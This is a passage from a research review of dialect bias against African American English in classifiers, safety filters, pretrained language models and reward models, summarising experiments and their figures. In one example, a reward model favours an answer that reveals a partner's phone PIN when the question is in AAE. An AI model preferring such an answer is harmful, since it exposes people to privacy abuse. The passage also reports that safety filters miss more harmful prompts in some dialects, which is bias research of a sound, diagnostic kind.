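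Removing every mention also differs from balancing because it takes away the harmless examples that could have corrected the model, leaving it with only its pretraining. Steed and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to bias against AAE.

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) found that reweighting had a limited effect too. The task was to judge how two sentences are related, and the weights were meant to weaken misleading links between words and labels. After fine-tuning on the reweighted data, a large version of RoBERTa still showed strong evidence of bias on two datasets. On a third dataset, only the models trained from scratch showed such evidence, so pretraining can sometimes protect against a bias.

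A developer can also intervene between the two stages. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model on one task with a debiasing objective, replacing its classification layer, and then fine-tuning it on a new task as usual. The tasks included hate speech detection. Steed and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such a step can reduce bias in later tasks.

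### Small changes to the fine-tuning mix

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) had more success with images in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to recognise gender, so that it would be strongly biased, and three others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs of faces for each of 11 new tasks. In seven tasks, the gender network ended up no more biased than the others. In the remaining four, which included recognising earrings and bags under the eyes, some of its bias carried over.

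More fine-tuning data removed the difference. About 512 photographs were enough for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Bias from pretraining carried over more when the feature was harder to see than gender and when it was strongly correlated with it.

Wang and Russakovsky then varied the label skew while keeping the numbers of men and women equal. In the original data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning data, either by using different photographs or by reweighting the ones they had, and left the test data alone. These are the results for MoCo, a widely used pretrained image model. The ranking score is the measure used earlier for detecting collapsed lungs (random guessing scores 0.5), and the gap is the difference between men's and women's false positive rates, in percentage points:

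| Women's share | Ranking score, different photographs | Gap | Ranking score, reweighting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Most of the gap disappeared before the data was fully balanced. Using different photographs worked better than reweighting, perhaps because they gave the model more examples of women with bags under their eyes. The small loss in the ranking score may partly reflect the test data, where gender still helped predict the label.

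They found something similar for under-representation. An image model was tested on recognising household objects from around the world after fine-tuning on 128 pictures, most of them from richer regions. When the share of pictures from the more varied collection rose from 10% to 20%, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. With the share still at 10%, a model pretrained on more varied pictures reached only 13.1%.

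That improvement took only about 13 more pictures of the scarce kind, but undersampling could not have supplied them because it only removes examples. Wang and Russakovsky also let fine-tuning change every layer of the network, which gives fine-tuning the best chance of overwriting what the model learned in pretraining.

### Balancing dialects in a pretrained filter

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, balanced dialects directly in the training data for a filter that blocks harmful requests to image generators. They collected 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on different mixes of these prompts, keeping the total number of training prompts the same.

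The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is the average difference in false positive rates between the five dialects and standard English, in percentage points.

| Standard English in training data | Accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0 | 68.2 | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | 97.7 | 84.6 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 99.95 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| One-sixth | 100.0 | 99.95 | 0.0 |

Full balance removed the gap, but so did a training set with only 1% dialect prompts, or roughly 40 out of about 4,150. At 0.5%, the gap fell from 5.2 to 3.0 points when training drew equally from every combination of dialect and label. The drop could be chance, because the gap typically varied by 6 or 7 points between runs.

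The filter failed because it was trained on almost no dialect text, which is not the main problem in the hate speech datasets. AAE makes up 9% of the Founta tweets, far more than the 1% that was enough to fix the filter. The rewritten prompts also kept their original labels, so every dialect had the same label mix and no annotator had judged AAE more harshly. The task was easy because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, and the filter could separate them almost perfectly. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the results may not carry over to what AAE speakers write.

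No published experiment appears to have varied the balance of dialects in the fine-tuning data of a current hate speech moderator. The closest is the emotion recognition work in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, described earlier.

### Associations from pretraining

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, measured what language models associate with AAE before fine-tuning for a task. They wrote prompts that never mentioned race by inserting a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and calculated the probability of each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They compared the probabilities for AAE and standard English tweets, some of which were translations of each other.

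The tests covered 12 models from five families: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words that the models associated most strongly with AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments with people since 1933. When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, the associations were much more positive. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing cannot explain it.

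The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports results from hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text written by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with AAE texts and 62.1% of cases with standard English texts. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with standard English texts.

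Larger models predicted AAE text better, but their hidden associations with its speakers were more negative. More AAE text in pretraining might likewise improve prediction without reducing this bias, but the experiment varied model size, not the share of AAE text.

Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, did not remove the hidden associations either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with this feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models openly associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0, while that of the words they associated with AAE stayed at about −1.

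All these models are now old. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found stereotypes in AAE text written by Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini, although the tone was more positive than in the human texts. Neither experiment measured how often a moderator wrongly flags AAE.

### Dialect bias in reward models

Developers usually use human feedback to train a language model through a second model, called a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model handles AAE badly, this training can pass the fault on to the language model.

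In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAE, then checked how often each model still gave the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 points (range 1 to 7), and the fall was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a model gave the higher score to refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the question was in standard English, but to the answer that gave a PIN when it was in AAE.

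All 17 models also scored the standard English answers higher than the AAE versions of the same answers. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The lower AAE scores in the first test may therefore partly reflect unnatural writing, since AAE-speaking students had rated similar rule-based text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The second test is limited too, because its texts were mostly tweets and the models scored them without a prompt.

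When the prompt was in AAE, every model preferred an answer in standard English. Whether this is a fault depends on what AAE speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less desirable than one that used standard English.

The datasets used to train these reward models contain little AAE, which Mire and colleagues consider a plausible but partial explanation for the lower accuracy. No published experiment appears to have tested this explanation by balancing the dialects in preference data. Mire and colleagues also doubt that more data would be enough, because prejudice from pretraining can persist despite later training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* proposes adjusting the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text), a remedy that doesn't depend on balancing.

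### Moderators that platforms don't train

Tests of ready-made moderators have found both more false flags and more missed harmful text in AAE than in standard English. Kim and colleagues ran their prompts through an open-source filter built on DistilBERT, which wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% of those in AAE. Typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount had almost no effect. OpenAI's moderation service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in either dialect, but it caught 26.9% of the harmful prompts in AAE, compared with 30.0% in standard English. Prompted language models seem to err more like the DistilBERT filter, since nearly all those in Törnberg's test flagged AAE more often.

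The choice of test examples can exaggerate such differences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a language model used as a hate speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But eight of its 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use in a friendly way, and the test included these for only some groups. When the sentences differed only in the group they mentioned, the gap between Black people and other groups fell to 3.6 percentage points. These statements were about Black people but not necessarily in AAE.

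Chance and Chang studied reclaimed slurs in more detail, using 100 posts for each of three slurs, labeled by members of the communities concerned. They tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service, and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. None agreed reliably with the community labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The moderation systems and the general-purpose models performed similarly.

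Part of the disagreement may come from the study's design. Three of the moderation systems cannot indicate whether a slur is reclaimed, so Chance and Chang counted any flag as labelling the slur derogatory. The labels are also uncertain because, as described earlier, Black annotators disagreed with one another.

A platform can at least change the instructions it gives a prompted model. Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, but these affected only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and changed those systems' stated reasons more than their decisions. A platform could instead make its moderator less sensitive to posts in AAE, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* warns that this would also give AAE speakers less protection from real abuse.

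The same paper describes a 2021 test in which four moderation models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all harmless posts with ordinary swearing. It suggests that the models had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but very few friendly uses of slurs. If so, the developer of a guard model would need to add friendly uses of those slurs, because using equal numbers of AAE and WAE posts would not guarantee that the training data included them.
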